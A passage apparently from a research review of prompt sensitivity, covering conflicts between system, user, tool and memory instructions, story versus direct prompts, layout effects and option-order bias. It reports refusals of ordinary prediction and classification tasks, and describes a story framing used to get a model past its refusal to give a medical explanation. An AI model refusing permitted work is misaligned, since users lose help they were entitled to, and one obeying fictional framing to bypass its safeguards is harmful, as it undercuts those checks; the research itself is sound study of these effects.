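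Each instruction can come from the operator, a repository's configuration, the user, a tool result or a saved memory note. Instructions from the operator and the repository's configuration both appear in the system message (the developer message on gpt-oss). Every source except the user has a text label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment." The experiments used 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, and ran the Qwen models both with and without reasoning. The resulting 26 model setups produced 1,887,356 scored replies.

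The table shows the range of results in each family. An instruction "wins" when the reply follows it, and the percentages exclude replies that followed no single source.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of the same two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later line wins, among user, tool and memory messages | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
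| Operator's line, first in the system or developer message, wins against a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

The top two rows use the same pair of instructions, a user's line and a memory note. Splitting them into separate messages cut the first line's share by 20 to 61 points, and in many Qwen configurations it changed which line the model usually followed. Testing contradictory rules in one message could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing them in two. On Qwen 3, the later line's advantage also shrank by 17 to 29 points when both lines came before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it.

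Qwen models usually followed the later message, even when the earlier one was the system message. The gpt-oss models usually followed the developer message, as they were trained to do. But 18% to 23% of their replies contained no scorable action, often because the reply was a request for missing content. Counting these and all other undecided replies as failures lowers the share that followed the developer message from 76% to 51% on gpt-oss-120b and from 63% to 35% on gpt-oss-20b.

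To separate role from label, the researchers sent the operator's line either in the real system message or as identical text, label included, in a user message. They also placed it before or after the competing instruction. These are the operator's win rates for three of the larger models:

| Model | Reasoning | System role, first | Label only, first | System role, last | Label only, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
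| Qwen3-14B | off | 9% | 25% | 51% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 22% | 27% | 64% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | on | 42% | 47% | not possible | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | on | 75% | 68% | 88% | 54% |

For Qwen3-14B, moving the operator's line from first to last raised its win rate by about 42 points in both reasoning modes. Changing the line's role made a smaller difference, and the real system role did worse than the label in three of the four comparisons. On gpt-oss-120b, the label could not reproduce the effect of the developer role. When the operator's line came last, its win rate was 33 points higher in the real developer role than when the same text was in a user message. One cell is empty because Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message unless it comes first.

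The effect of the role also depended on the task. This table gives the win rate in the real role minus the win rate with the label only, in points, with the operator's line first:

| Model | Reasoning | Tool and file-write | Ordering and refusal | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | off | −17 | −19 | −2 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | on | −12 | 0 | +13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | on | −14 | +26 | +14 |

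In tool and file-write tasks, the real role lowered the operator's win rate by 6 to 49 points in all 26 configurations. The researchers noticed this pattern on one random half of the scenarios, and it held on both halves in 25 configurations. They warn that the tool definitions, rather than the role marker, might cause the loss, because only the real system instruction appears next to them. Format tasks, which need no tools, showed no reliable loss in any configuration.

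The presence of tool definitions cannot fully explain the gpt-oss result, though, because its ordering and refusal tasks also included tools, and in those tasks the developer role raised the operator's win rate by 19 to 26 points. Whatever the cause, when these models chose a tool, they were less likely to follow a policy in the system message than the same policy at the start of a user message.

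Most of these instructions were single lines, and longer prompts could change the results. Laddha and colleagues put instructions from 50 scenarios inside realistic text, including operator prompts of about 200 words. The operator's win rate fell from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b and from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen models, the rate rose in some configurations and fell in others.

### Signs of the conflict inside the models

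Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, looked for signs of these conflicts in models' internal activity. They first measured how eight models behaved with 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as replying in JSON or in plain English. Each pair appeared in four conditions:

| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | one rule | the task |
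| B | none | one rule and the task |
| C | one rule | the opposite rule and the task |
| D | none | both rules and the task |

Every model followed a lone rule at least 94% of the time, whether the rule was in the system message or the user message. When the two messages gave conflicting rules, the share of replies that followed the system's rule ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. The near-perfect scores on lone rules are partly a result of the scoring, since the researchers set many of the thresholds for counting a rule as followed to maximize measured accuracy in those tests. That choice could not have produced the wide range among models when the rules conflicted.

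Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured the effect of the system message itself by subtracting the first rule's success rate in D from the system rule's success rate in C. The difference was +45 points for Gemma-4-31B and about +20 for gpt-oss-20b and a smaller Gemma 4 model. It was close to zero for Gemma-3-27B and the smallest Gemma 4 model, and negative for Qwen2.5-7B (−15) and two Llama models (−26 and −29). They call the models with negative scores "anti-hierarchy" because these models followed a rule in the system message less often than the first of two rules in a user message.

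The negative scores could also come from splitting the rules across two messages, even if the system marker had no effect. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, the first rule usually won when both rules were in one message, as in D, but often lost when they were in separate messages, as in C. Gemma-3-27B's score fits this explanation, because its template merges the system text into the user message and its score was almost exactly zero. Laddha and colleagues tested none of the models with negative scores, so this remains a conjecture. The positive scores are stronger evidence for a role effect, because splitting the message would normally work against the first rule.

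The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the numbers passing between a model's layers to predict what the model will do. Using Llama-3.1-8B's activity just before it began to reply, the best probe predicted which rule the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on replies that followed the system message and replies that followed the user message), so the outcome was largely settled by that point. A classifier given only the rules, the wording style and which message held which rule reached 80%.

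The best probes reached 95% for Qwen2.5-7B and 93% for gpt-oss-20b, but they used activity at tokens the models had already generated, so these results are weaker evidence that the models chose in advance.

A probe can predict an outcome from a model's activity without identifying the cause. For example, a model about to write JSON presumably carries information about JSON in its activity, whatever led it to choose that format. To test whether the directions found by probes can change behaviour, Balp-Straffon and colleagues averaged the directions from four probes and added the result to Llama's activity at layer 12 while it was writing. On four conflicts, the share of replies that followed the system's rule rose from 13% to 53%, excluding broken text. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share to only 16%, so the most accurate probe was a poor guide to what would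 change the model's behaviour.

The intervention also had little effect in two of the eight cases, which came from running the four conflicts in both directions. The scoring program counted one reply as a success even though the model switched to the future tense when it should have used the present. The experiment shows that activity at this layer can influence which rule one model follows, but not why Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user or why Gemma-4-31B does not.

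### From conflicts to ordinary selection tasks

Most selection tasks contain no deliberate conflict. The shop, for example, has one routing instruction and only needs to decide where to put it. A message's role can decide nearly every conflict and still make no difference when there is no conflict. Hierarchy training aims for this pattern. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to favour the system message in a conflict, but to give the same reply to compatible instructions wherever they appeared. Llama-3.1-8B behaved somewhat similarly, but with the ranking reversed. It followed the system message's rule in only 10% of conflicts, yet followed a lone rule at least 94% of the time, whichever message it was in.

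A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model picks each of two options equally often without instructions, and an instruction adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the option it names, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Call this amount s for the system message and u for the user message. The model picks the option named by a lone instruction with log-odds of s or u, and in a conflict it picks the system message's option with log-odds of s − u. If it picks that option in 10% of conflicts, s − u = ln(0.10/0.90), or about −2.2. So u is about 2.2 higher than s, but the conflict result doesn't determine either value.

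| Lone system instruction followed | s | u | Lone user instruction followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.9 | 5.1 | 99% | 4 points |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.6 | 93% | 33 points |

The same conflict result could come from a small placement effect or a very large one. Placement should matter most when the model follows the instruction only weakly, perhaps because the instruction is difficult to apply or goes against a habit. Lin's results fit this, since placement affected GPT-5.4 without reasoning but not GPT-5.5, for which the task was easier. But models may not combine instructions in such a simple way. Laddha and colleagues estimated a fixed strength for each source from two-way conflicts. Including those strengths in a forecast based on position improved predictions of larger conflicts in only 15 of 26 configurations.

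The source of an instruction can also matter when no other instruction conflicts with it. In the same experiments, models followed a single instruction more often when it came from the user than when it appeared in a tool result, by up to 25 points. The difference was statistically clear in 23 of the 26 configurations. However, there is good reason for models to treat tool results as information rather than requests, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of moving an instruction between the system and user messages.

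Conflict experiments apply more directly when an ordinary prompt contains a conflict by accident. A customer charged twice might write "please pass this to your returns team", which conflicts with the shop's instruction to choose the team by the nature of the problem. An outdated schema description or a forgotten default system message can also conflict with the instruction. In Laddha and colleagues' two-way conflicts, at most 3% of the replies that followed one side mentioned the disagreement or hedged about it, so an evaluator would usually see only a wrong answer. The shop could remove the customer's request from those messages and run them again with the instruction in each position, to tell this kind of error from a failure to understand the complaint.

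## Experiments that compare a direct instruction with a story or another framing

Unlike moving an instruction to another message, turning it into a story always changes its wording. The story about Dana and the support desk, for example, changed several things at once, any of which could affect a model's score. Published comparisons of stories with direct questions have the same problem, and the two most relevant, both about forecasting, have opposite results.

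### Predicting the 2022 Academy Awards

In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on events from 2022. They ran the tests in spring 2023, when OpenAI said both models' training data ended in September 2021. In the direct prompt, they listed the nominees for an award, asked which was most likely to win, and told the model to consider the buzz and past patterns. In the story prompt, they listed the same nominees but asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants each ran every prompt 50 times on each model, giving 100 replies per prompt per model.

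The table shows the share of replies that named the actual winner. Guessing would score 20% on the acting awards, which had five nominees each, and 10% on Best Picture, which had ten.

| Award (winner) | ChatGPT-3.5, direct | ChatGPT-3.5, story | ChatGPT-4, direct | ChatGPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Actor (Will Smith) | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
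| Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Actress (Jessica Chastain) | at most 32% | at most 31% | 13% | 42% |
| Picture (*CODA*) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

The story raised ChatGPT-4's score on every award, though the model still missed Best Picture in 82 of 100 scenes. ChatGPT-3.5 often named the same wrong person, choosing J. K. Simmons as Supporting Actor in 83% of its scenes and Olivia Colman as Best Actress in 69%.

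As with Lin's repeated runs, a hundred replies about one award count as one test item, so the experiment has only five outcomes to predict. The story's advantage is much smaller by that count, because when ChatGPT-4 named a single nominee in reply to the direct prompt, its most common choices for Actor and Supporting Actress were already the winners, Smith and DeBose.

Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly inflation and unemployment figures, which are numbers rather than options from a list. Both models refused the direct request every time, so there is no direct score to compare with the story's. A scene in which an unnamed economist lectures to students produced mostly wrong figures. A scene in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech worked better. ChatGPT-4's unemployment figures followed the real decline, but its inflation figures were closer to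 a survey of consumers' expectations than to actual inflation. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine made its figures less accurate, even though the invasion was relevant.

Neither prompt worked on four other questions, which Pham and Cunningham chose because nothing in the training data could help to answer them. The questions were about the last four teams in the 2022 US college basketball tournament, its champion, winning lottery numbers and the highest-grossing films of early 2022.

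### Forecasts where the direct prompt did better

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tried a similar story on 12 newer models and 464 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended. With both prompts, the models received the same news summaries and gave the probability that each event would happen.

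Lu scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The table gives scores for the main set of 334 questions and a second set of 130, for which Lu collected the news on the day each question opened. Each model forecast every question five times, and the scores use the median forecast.

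| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, story | Second set, direct | Second set, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
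| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.307 |

The direct prompt did better for 11 of the 12 models on the main set and for 10 on the second. On the main set, six of the gaps are at least two standard errors, assuming the two conditions are independent. The cases where the direct prompt did not do better all come from Qwen models, and their differences are well within what chance could produce.

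Estimating a probability is a different task from picking an option, and the Brier score can change when the picks do not. Suppose a forecaster favours the right answer on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If the forecaster always gives its favoured answer a probability of 80%, the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If it always gives that answer 99%, the score worsens to about 0.196. The accuracy of its yes-or-no picks would be 80% in both cases.

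The story may have lowered o3's score more by making it overconfident than by worsening its judgement about which events would happen. Lu's story was a script in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, look back on the event the day after it did or did not happen. The prompt said that their models were never wrong, which invites extreme probabilities, and the standard errors suggest that o3 gave them. On 334 questions, they imply that o3's squared errors had a standard deviation of about 0.36 with the story. Forecasts of only 0% or 100% with the same average score would give 0.40. With the direct prompt, the standard deviation was 0.18, when all-or-nothing forecasts would have given 0.34. The two Claude models were underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

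The prompts also allowed different amounts of reasoning. The direct prompt asked for base rates, arguments on each side and a final check, while the story prompt limited the script to 150 words. Restricting a reply can lower accuracy. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), a diffusion language model, which does not have to write its text from left to right, solved 46% of 247 school mathematics problems when told to give only the answer, and 78% when the prompt specified only the form of the last line. But the word limit cannot explain all of Lu's results, because the story prompt hurt o3 and o3-pro, which reason before they write the visible reply, more than it hurt GPT-4o, which has no such stage.

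### Why a story might help

Pham and Cunningham's main explanation is that the story avoided refusals. They suspect that OpenAI had discouraged ChatGPT from making predictions. In their medical example, ChatGPT-4 would not suggest a cause for a headache and blood in the urine, but it wrote a scene for a play in which a doctor mentioned infection, kidney stones and cancer.

If the story only reduced refusals and hedging, it should increase the number of replies that name one nominee, but those names should be right no more often than before. The published counts allow a partial test:

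| Model and award | Direct replies naming one nominee | Correct among those | Correct story replies out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, Actor | 17 | 17 (100%) | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4, Actor | 26 | 19 (73%) | 97 |
| ChatGPT-4, Supporting Actress | at most 57 | 35 (at least 61%) | 99 |
| ChatGPT-4, Actress | about 60 | 13 (22%) | 42 |

ChatGPT-3.5's gain on Best Actor came entirely from answering more often, because whenever it named one person in reply to the direct prompt, that person was Smith. For Best Actress, ChatGPT-4's single picks were right about as often as guesses when it got the direct prompt and nearly twice as often when it got the story, so the story also seems to have changed whom it chose. However, this is only one award, and the picks the model made when it answered may not be typical of those it would have made where it refused. A direct prompt that required exactly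 one name would have been a useful control.

The researchers' scoring of the replies could also have created part of the gap. They put replies that named several nominees in a separate category, so a direct reply that discussed two favourites and leaned towards Smith might have earned no credit. A scene that ends with the presenter opening the envelope rarely leaves doubt about which nominee the model picked. If scoring contributed to the gap, scoring the same direct replies more generously should narrow it, but the published totals are not detailed enough to check this.

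The way an evaluator scores invalid replies can reverse a ranking of models. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) had three models sort news headlines into nine categories, and they measured accuracy only on valid replies. Google's PaLM 2 came first with 62%, just ahead of ChatGPT with 61%. But PaLM 2 often refused the task, and only about 21% of its replies were valid. If invalid replies had counted as wrong, PaLM 2 would have come last with about 13%, while ChatGPT would have scored 57%.

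A story may also help because it resembles the model's training text. News reports and fiction about award ceremonies usually go on to name a winner, while articles that predict one often hedge. If this is the reason, stories should help even when the model never refuses, and probably more in models without chat training. Powell's advantage over the unnamed economist fits this explanation, since the training data presumably contained many of Powell's speeches. Lu's results count against it as a general rule, as do those of *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), where chat-trained models read short passages about a character with a false belief. They averaged 62% when the prompt ended with a question and 59.4% when they had to complete the passage, although the best single score, 74.4%, came from completion. *StoryCoder* (2026) does report consistent gains in code generation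 when programming problems are rewritten as narratives, but a language model rewrote them and may also have made them clearer.

ChatGPT-4 might also have seen the 2022 results, because a model's stated cut-off does not guarantee that no later text was used in training. The story's 2022 setting could then have prompted it to recall an outcome that the direct question presented as unknown. Naming Kotsur 100 times out of 100 looks more like memory than forecasting, but it is weak evidence because ChatGPT-3.5 was almost as consistent about Simmons, who lost. A model that had read about Kotsur's award would probably also have read that his film, *CODA*, won Best Picture. The failures on basketball and box-office results are further evidence against a leak. The Oscar tests also ended on 4 May 2023, about a week before OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers web browsing, so the answers probably did not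 come from a web search. Ruling out a leak would still require searching the training data.

The story gave no advantage on Lu's questions, whose answers could not have leaked through training. This result fits the leak explanation and the refusal explanation equally well. Lu mentions refusals only by the two DeepSeek models, on nine questions about China and Taiwan, so there were few refusals for a story to prevent.

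### Headers, personas and background text

A story both adds information and changes the presentation. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, varied information and presentation separately, using codebooks that economists had written for human annotators. One codebook explains how to tell a promise from empty talk. The other two explain how to grade the strategic thinking in a message, on a scale of 0 to 3 for a voting game and 0 to 5 for a set of coordination games. The codebook was always in the system message and the text to classify in the user message, so the study does not test the effect of placement.

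The table shows agreement with the human annotators, in percent, for the strongest and the smallest of the four models.

| Model | Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | one-line definitions | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | full codebook | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | full codebook and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | one-line definitions | 64.1 | 53.1 | 38.8 |
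| Qwen3.5-9B | full codebook | 63.3 | 70.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | full codebook and examples | 78.5 | 82.8 | 68.2 |

A codebook written for people works as a prompt, at least for these tasks. Agreement was 82–88% for GPT-5.4 and 68–87% for the other three models, though Çelebi and Penczynski's summary gives the first range for all four. The definitions mattered most for strategic thinking, where the categories come from a technical theory. For promises, a more familiar idea, the worked examples helped most.

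Headers and bullet lists had very little effect when the prompt included the full codebook. Çelebi and Penczynski compared their standard layout, which uses both, with four plainer ones on three tasks and four models, and only 2 of the 48 comparisons were significant, one in each direction. A persona, such as a behavioural economist who is an expert in the theory, never had a significant effect by itself with the full codebook. A sentence naming the kind of game slightly raised GPT-5.4's scores, by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 on the coordination games. With one-line definitions instead of the full codebook, framing affected scores more often, raising some models' scores and lowering others'.

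Whether background text helped depended on what else the prompt contained. In the voting game, explaining the theory helped a lot when the definitions were only one line long. Describing the experiment without the theory helped little and sometimes made results worse. When the prompt included the full definitions, neither addition made much difference to the two large models, and the two smaller models did best with little or no background. GPT-5.4 also handled irrelevant filler and the full original codebook, which included notes on annotators' pay.

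The researchers counted a difference as significant only at p < 0.001, so some small effects may have gone undetected. They also kept only the messages on which both annotators had agreed, which removed the most ambiguous cases, where a change in framing might be most likely to change the answer. Still, the results give a reason to be careful with stories, because a scene that happens to explain a category better than the direct prompt does may raise accuracy for a reason unrelated to fiction.

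### Choices with no right answer

All of these studies could check answers against an outcome or a human label. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead studied a choice that is purely a matter of taste. It gave six models a list of 200 constraints for a piece of fiction, 50 each on events, style, characters and setting, and asked for the 20 most useful. The order of the list changed on every run. The models returned 20 options instead of one, so this is not quite a selection task as defined here.

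The models received one of three instructions. The basic one told the model that it was a writer, the second described a highly skilled writer known for technical excellence, and the creative one described an innovative writer who breaks conventions. Over 2,880 runs, the models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, and style constraints made up roughly seven of the 20 picks. The instruction did not significantly change that preference, but it did change the other choices. Compared with the basic instruction, the creative one reduced event picks by 19% and character picks by 29%, and raised setting picks by 36%. The instruction about technical excellence led to nearly the same number of event and character picks as the basic one.

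These shifts are prompt sensitivity, but it would be wrong to call them errors. A model that chooses a stranger setting when told to be unconventional may simply be following the instruction. Without a right answer, an evaluator needs a different standard, such as whether the picks stay the same when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Jung and colleagues' three instructions ask for different things, so the experiment cannot show how stable the models' picks are by that standard.

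### The missing three-way comparison

No published study appears to compare the instructional, narrative and system-user formats on the same selection task. Rouzegar and Makrehchi compared the instructional and system-user formats, and Pham and Cunningham compared a direct question with a story. Other studies use a single format. For example, *SESGO* (2025), a Spanish-language test of stereotypes, puts the instruction to choose one of three options in the system message and the question in the user message.

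Testing just the three formats would leave a gap, because they differ in both wording and placement. A fourth prompt fills it:

| | Instructions in the user message | Instructions in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Direct wording | instructional format | system-user format |
| Story wording | narrative format | scene in the system message, item in the user message |

With all four prompts, the shop in the routing example could measure the effect of the story in each position and the effect of placement with each wording. Every prompt should contain the same team names and definitions, in the same order for a given customer message, and the same closing request for one name. The reply limit and reasoning setting should also match. The shop would need newly written messages to keep leaked answers out of the test.

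One story is not enough to represent stories in general. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses 450 pairs of prompts that differ only in asking for a story or an explanation, across 90 topics and five wordings. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) changes only the opening instruction and keeps the question, the options and the answer cue fixed. The shop could likewise write five scenes and five direct instructions, and check whether results differ more between the two groups than within them. It should also try the direct instruction after a scene of the same length that has nothing to do with routing, in case extra text alone affects the answer.

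For each format, the shop should report refusals, other invalid replies and accuracy separately. It should also compare accuracy on only the messages that received a valid reply in every format. If the story's advantage disappears on those messages, it probably came from getting more usable replies.

Suppose the true difference between two formats is 5 percentage points, and switching between them on the same messages changes 15% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The shop would need about 470 messages for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, or about 625 if it divides that threshold among three comparisons. Testing Gemma 3 would be a useful check on the setup. It has no system role, so a large gap between its instructional and system-user scores would point to a mistake in the experiment.

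## Experiments that vary layout, wording and option order

Moving an instruction to another message or turning it into a story is a fairly large change to a prompt. Other experiments make many much smaller changes, such as replacing a colon with a dash. In these sweeps, researchers keep the model, the items and the meaning of the prompt fixed, run many equivalent versions and report the spread of scores. The spread indicates how different a published score could have been with another equivalent prompt.

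### Punctuation and spacing in older models

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar that generates equivalent prompt layouts. Equivalent layouts have the same fields with the same names, such as "Passage" and "Answer", and differ only in the separator after each name, the spacing between fields, capitalization, and the numbering style for any options. The worked examples and their order stay the same.

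"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" (Sclar et al., 2023) tested ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Across the Llama 2 and Falcon models, the median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B.

Even one small edit could change accuracy greatly. On a task that sorts short passages into four kinds of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 4% to 83%. The accuracy with colons was far below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, so the colons may have led the model to name one rare category almost every time.

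Sclar and colleagues then searched 320 layouts per task for the best and the worst. The median spread between the two was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56, and 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B, with a maximum of 87.6. These spreads compare extremes, so they overstate the difference an evaluator would usually see. If accuracy across layouts followed a bell curve, the spread over ten layouts would be about 2.7 times the average gap between two random layouts, and the spread over 320 would be about five times that gap. GPT-3.5's median spread of 6.4 points would then correspond to an average gap of just over one point. But real distributions can be lopsided, with most layouts doing about equally well and a few failing badly.

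The choice of layout could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that it would trail by at least 2 points with a different layout. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison fair.

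It was also hard to predict which layouts would work. Sclar and colleagues found that two small edits in a row moved accuracy in the same direction in about a third of the sequences they tested, which is what random ordering would produce. This would happen more often if small edits had steady effects.

Markup could matter as much as punctuation. On MMLU's international law questions, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did 42% better with a prompt written in JSON than with one in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. This was only one of 57 subjects, so the result is better evidence of how bad the problem could get than of how common it was.

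### Smaller spreads in larger models

Two years later, *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) repeated this kind of sweep with ten layouts and 52 tasks, using up to 1,000 examples per task. It tested eight small models (1 to 9 billion parameters) from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. The table compares GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 with two of the small models on those ten tasks.

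| Model | Accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |

GPT-4.1 was only slightly more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its spread was about a sixth as large. Its average score was far from 100%, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the difference in spread. This is good evidence that the larger models were less sensitive to layout, although their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some individual tasks.

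Part of GPT-4.1's remaining 3.2-point spread may be chance. The best of ten scores will beat the worst even if all ten layouts are equally good. Suppose no layout is better overall, but for any two layouts, the model answers 10% of the items correctly with only one of them. On 1,000 items, the expected spread over ten such layouts is about 2.2 points. GPT-4.1's actual rate could be higher or lower, but a spread of 2 or 3 points on a test of this size is weak evidence that some layouts are better than others.

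Model size is one of several factors associated with lower sensitivity. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, a study of 50 open models, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found lower sensitivity in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and in prompts with worked examples. Their measure is based on how the model combines words, as it must to read "green hand" as "beginner". They hide different combinations of words in a question, record the log-odds of the right answer each time, and calculate what each group of words adds jointly.

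In the cases Qin and colleagues illustrate, a trivial change to the template made 60% to 80% of the important contributions of groups of words change sign, more than double or fall by more than half, even when the answer stayed the same. They take this as a sign of hidden instability, but part of it could come from how the contributions are calculated. The contribution of a group of k words is a sum of 2ᵏ log-odds with alternating signs, so independent errors of size e in the log-odds produce an error of about 2^(k/2) × e in the contribution. For eight words, that is 16 times the original error. Consistent with this, they found the most instability in the larger groups.

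#### Which remedies worked

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested ways to make the eight small models less sensitive. The table compares three methods with ordinary prompts containing two worked examples.

| Method | How it works | Spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | corrects for answers that the prompt makes likelier on every item | lower on 6 of 8 models | higher on all 8 |
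| Template ensemble | averages the answer probabilities from several layouts | lower on 4 of 8 | lower on average |
| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | trains the model on the same examples in different layouts | lower on 1, higher on 1 | much higher on average |

Batch calibration takes the log-probability the model gives to an answer and subtracts that answer's average log-probability over a batch of items. If a layout makes the shop's model give "Billing" a higher log-probability on every message, the average for "Billing" also rises, so subtracting it cancels the increase. The method needs no training and almost no extra computation.

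Batch calibration assumes that the answers are about equally common. If 90% of the messages belong to Billing, the average for "Billing" should be high, and subtracting it makes the model name the other teams too often. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by cutting their datasets until one answer made up 90% of each. Batch calibration's performance dropped the most, and its average rank fell below that of the ordinary prompts. A shop that knows most of its messages concern billing would need to adjust the method before using it.

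The template ensemble lost accuracy because one bad layout could distort the average. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers instead took a majority vote across layouts, which also does not require the models' internal probabilities. The vote cut the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and accuracy stayed the same.

### Option-order bias

The order of the options is another arbitrary feature of many selection tasks. Option-order bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in the list. To measure it, a researcher gives the model each item several times, rearranging the options so that each one appears in every place equally often. A model that responds only to the content will then choose each place equally often. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations of the list are enough to put each option in each place once.

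When options are rearranged under fixed letters, a model that keeps choosing A may prefer either the first position or the letter itself. Brucks and Toubia (2025) separated these two causes in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. They gave models three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked whether the second or third set was closer to the first. The sets were drawn at random, so an unbiased model should have no overall preference between the second and third.

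For each of 180 triplets, the researchers wrote 32 prompts by combining five two-way choices:

- letters or symbols as labels
- the order of the labels
- the order of the sets
- asking which set was closer or which was farther
- asking for an explanation or for none

The table shows the share of replies that chose the first of the two candidate sets, and the share that chose B over C when the labels were letters.

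| Model | Chose the first set | Chose B over C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53% | 64% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 63% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 | 58% | 77% |

Replacing letter labels with unfamiliar symbols weakened GPT-4's label bias but strengthened its preference for the first position. It chose the first set 54% of the time with letters and 73% of the time with symbols. So when a model seems to favour the first option in an ordinary lettered test, it may mostly be favouring the letter.

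The effects of position and label combined in the most natural version of the prompt, which labelled the sets A, B and C and asked which was closer. GPT-4 chose B, the first candidate, in 92% of cases. If the content decides the answer, the model picks the same set in both orders, so it chooses B once and C once. Leaving aside failed replies, a 92% share for B means this can have happened for at most about one triplet in six.

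Asking for an explanation reduced GPT-4's preference for the first set from 68% to 58%, but increased GPT-3's. In a second experiment, which used single words, telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference, while telling Llama 3.1 the same thing made it favour the second item. The size and even the direction of these effects therefore differed between models, although a Columbia Business School press release, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), describes them all as a bias of "ChatGPT". The version of GPT-4 in the experiment was more than two years old when the press release came out.

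#### What balancing the order corrects

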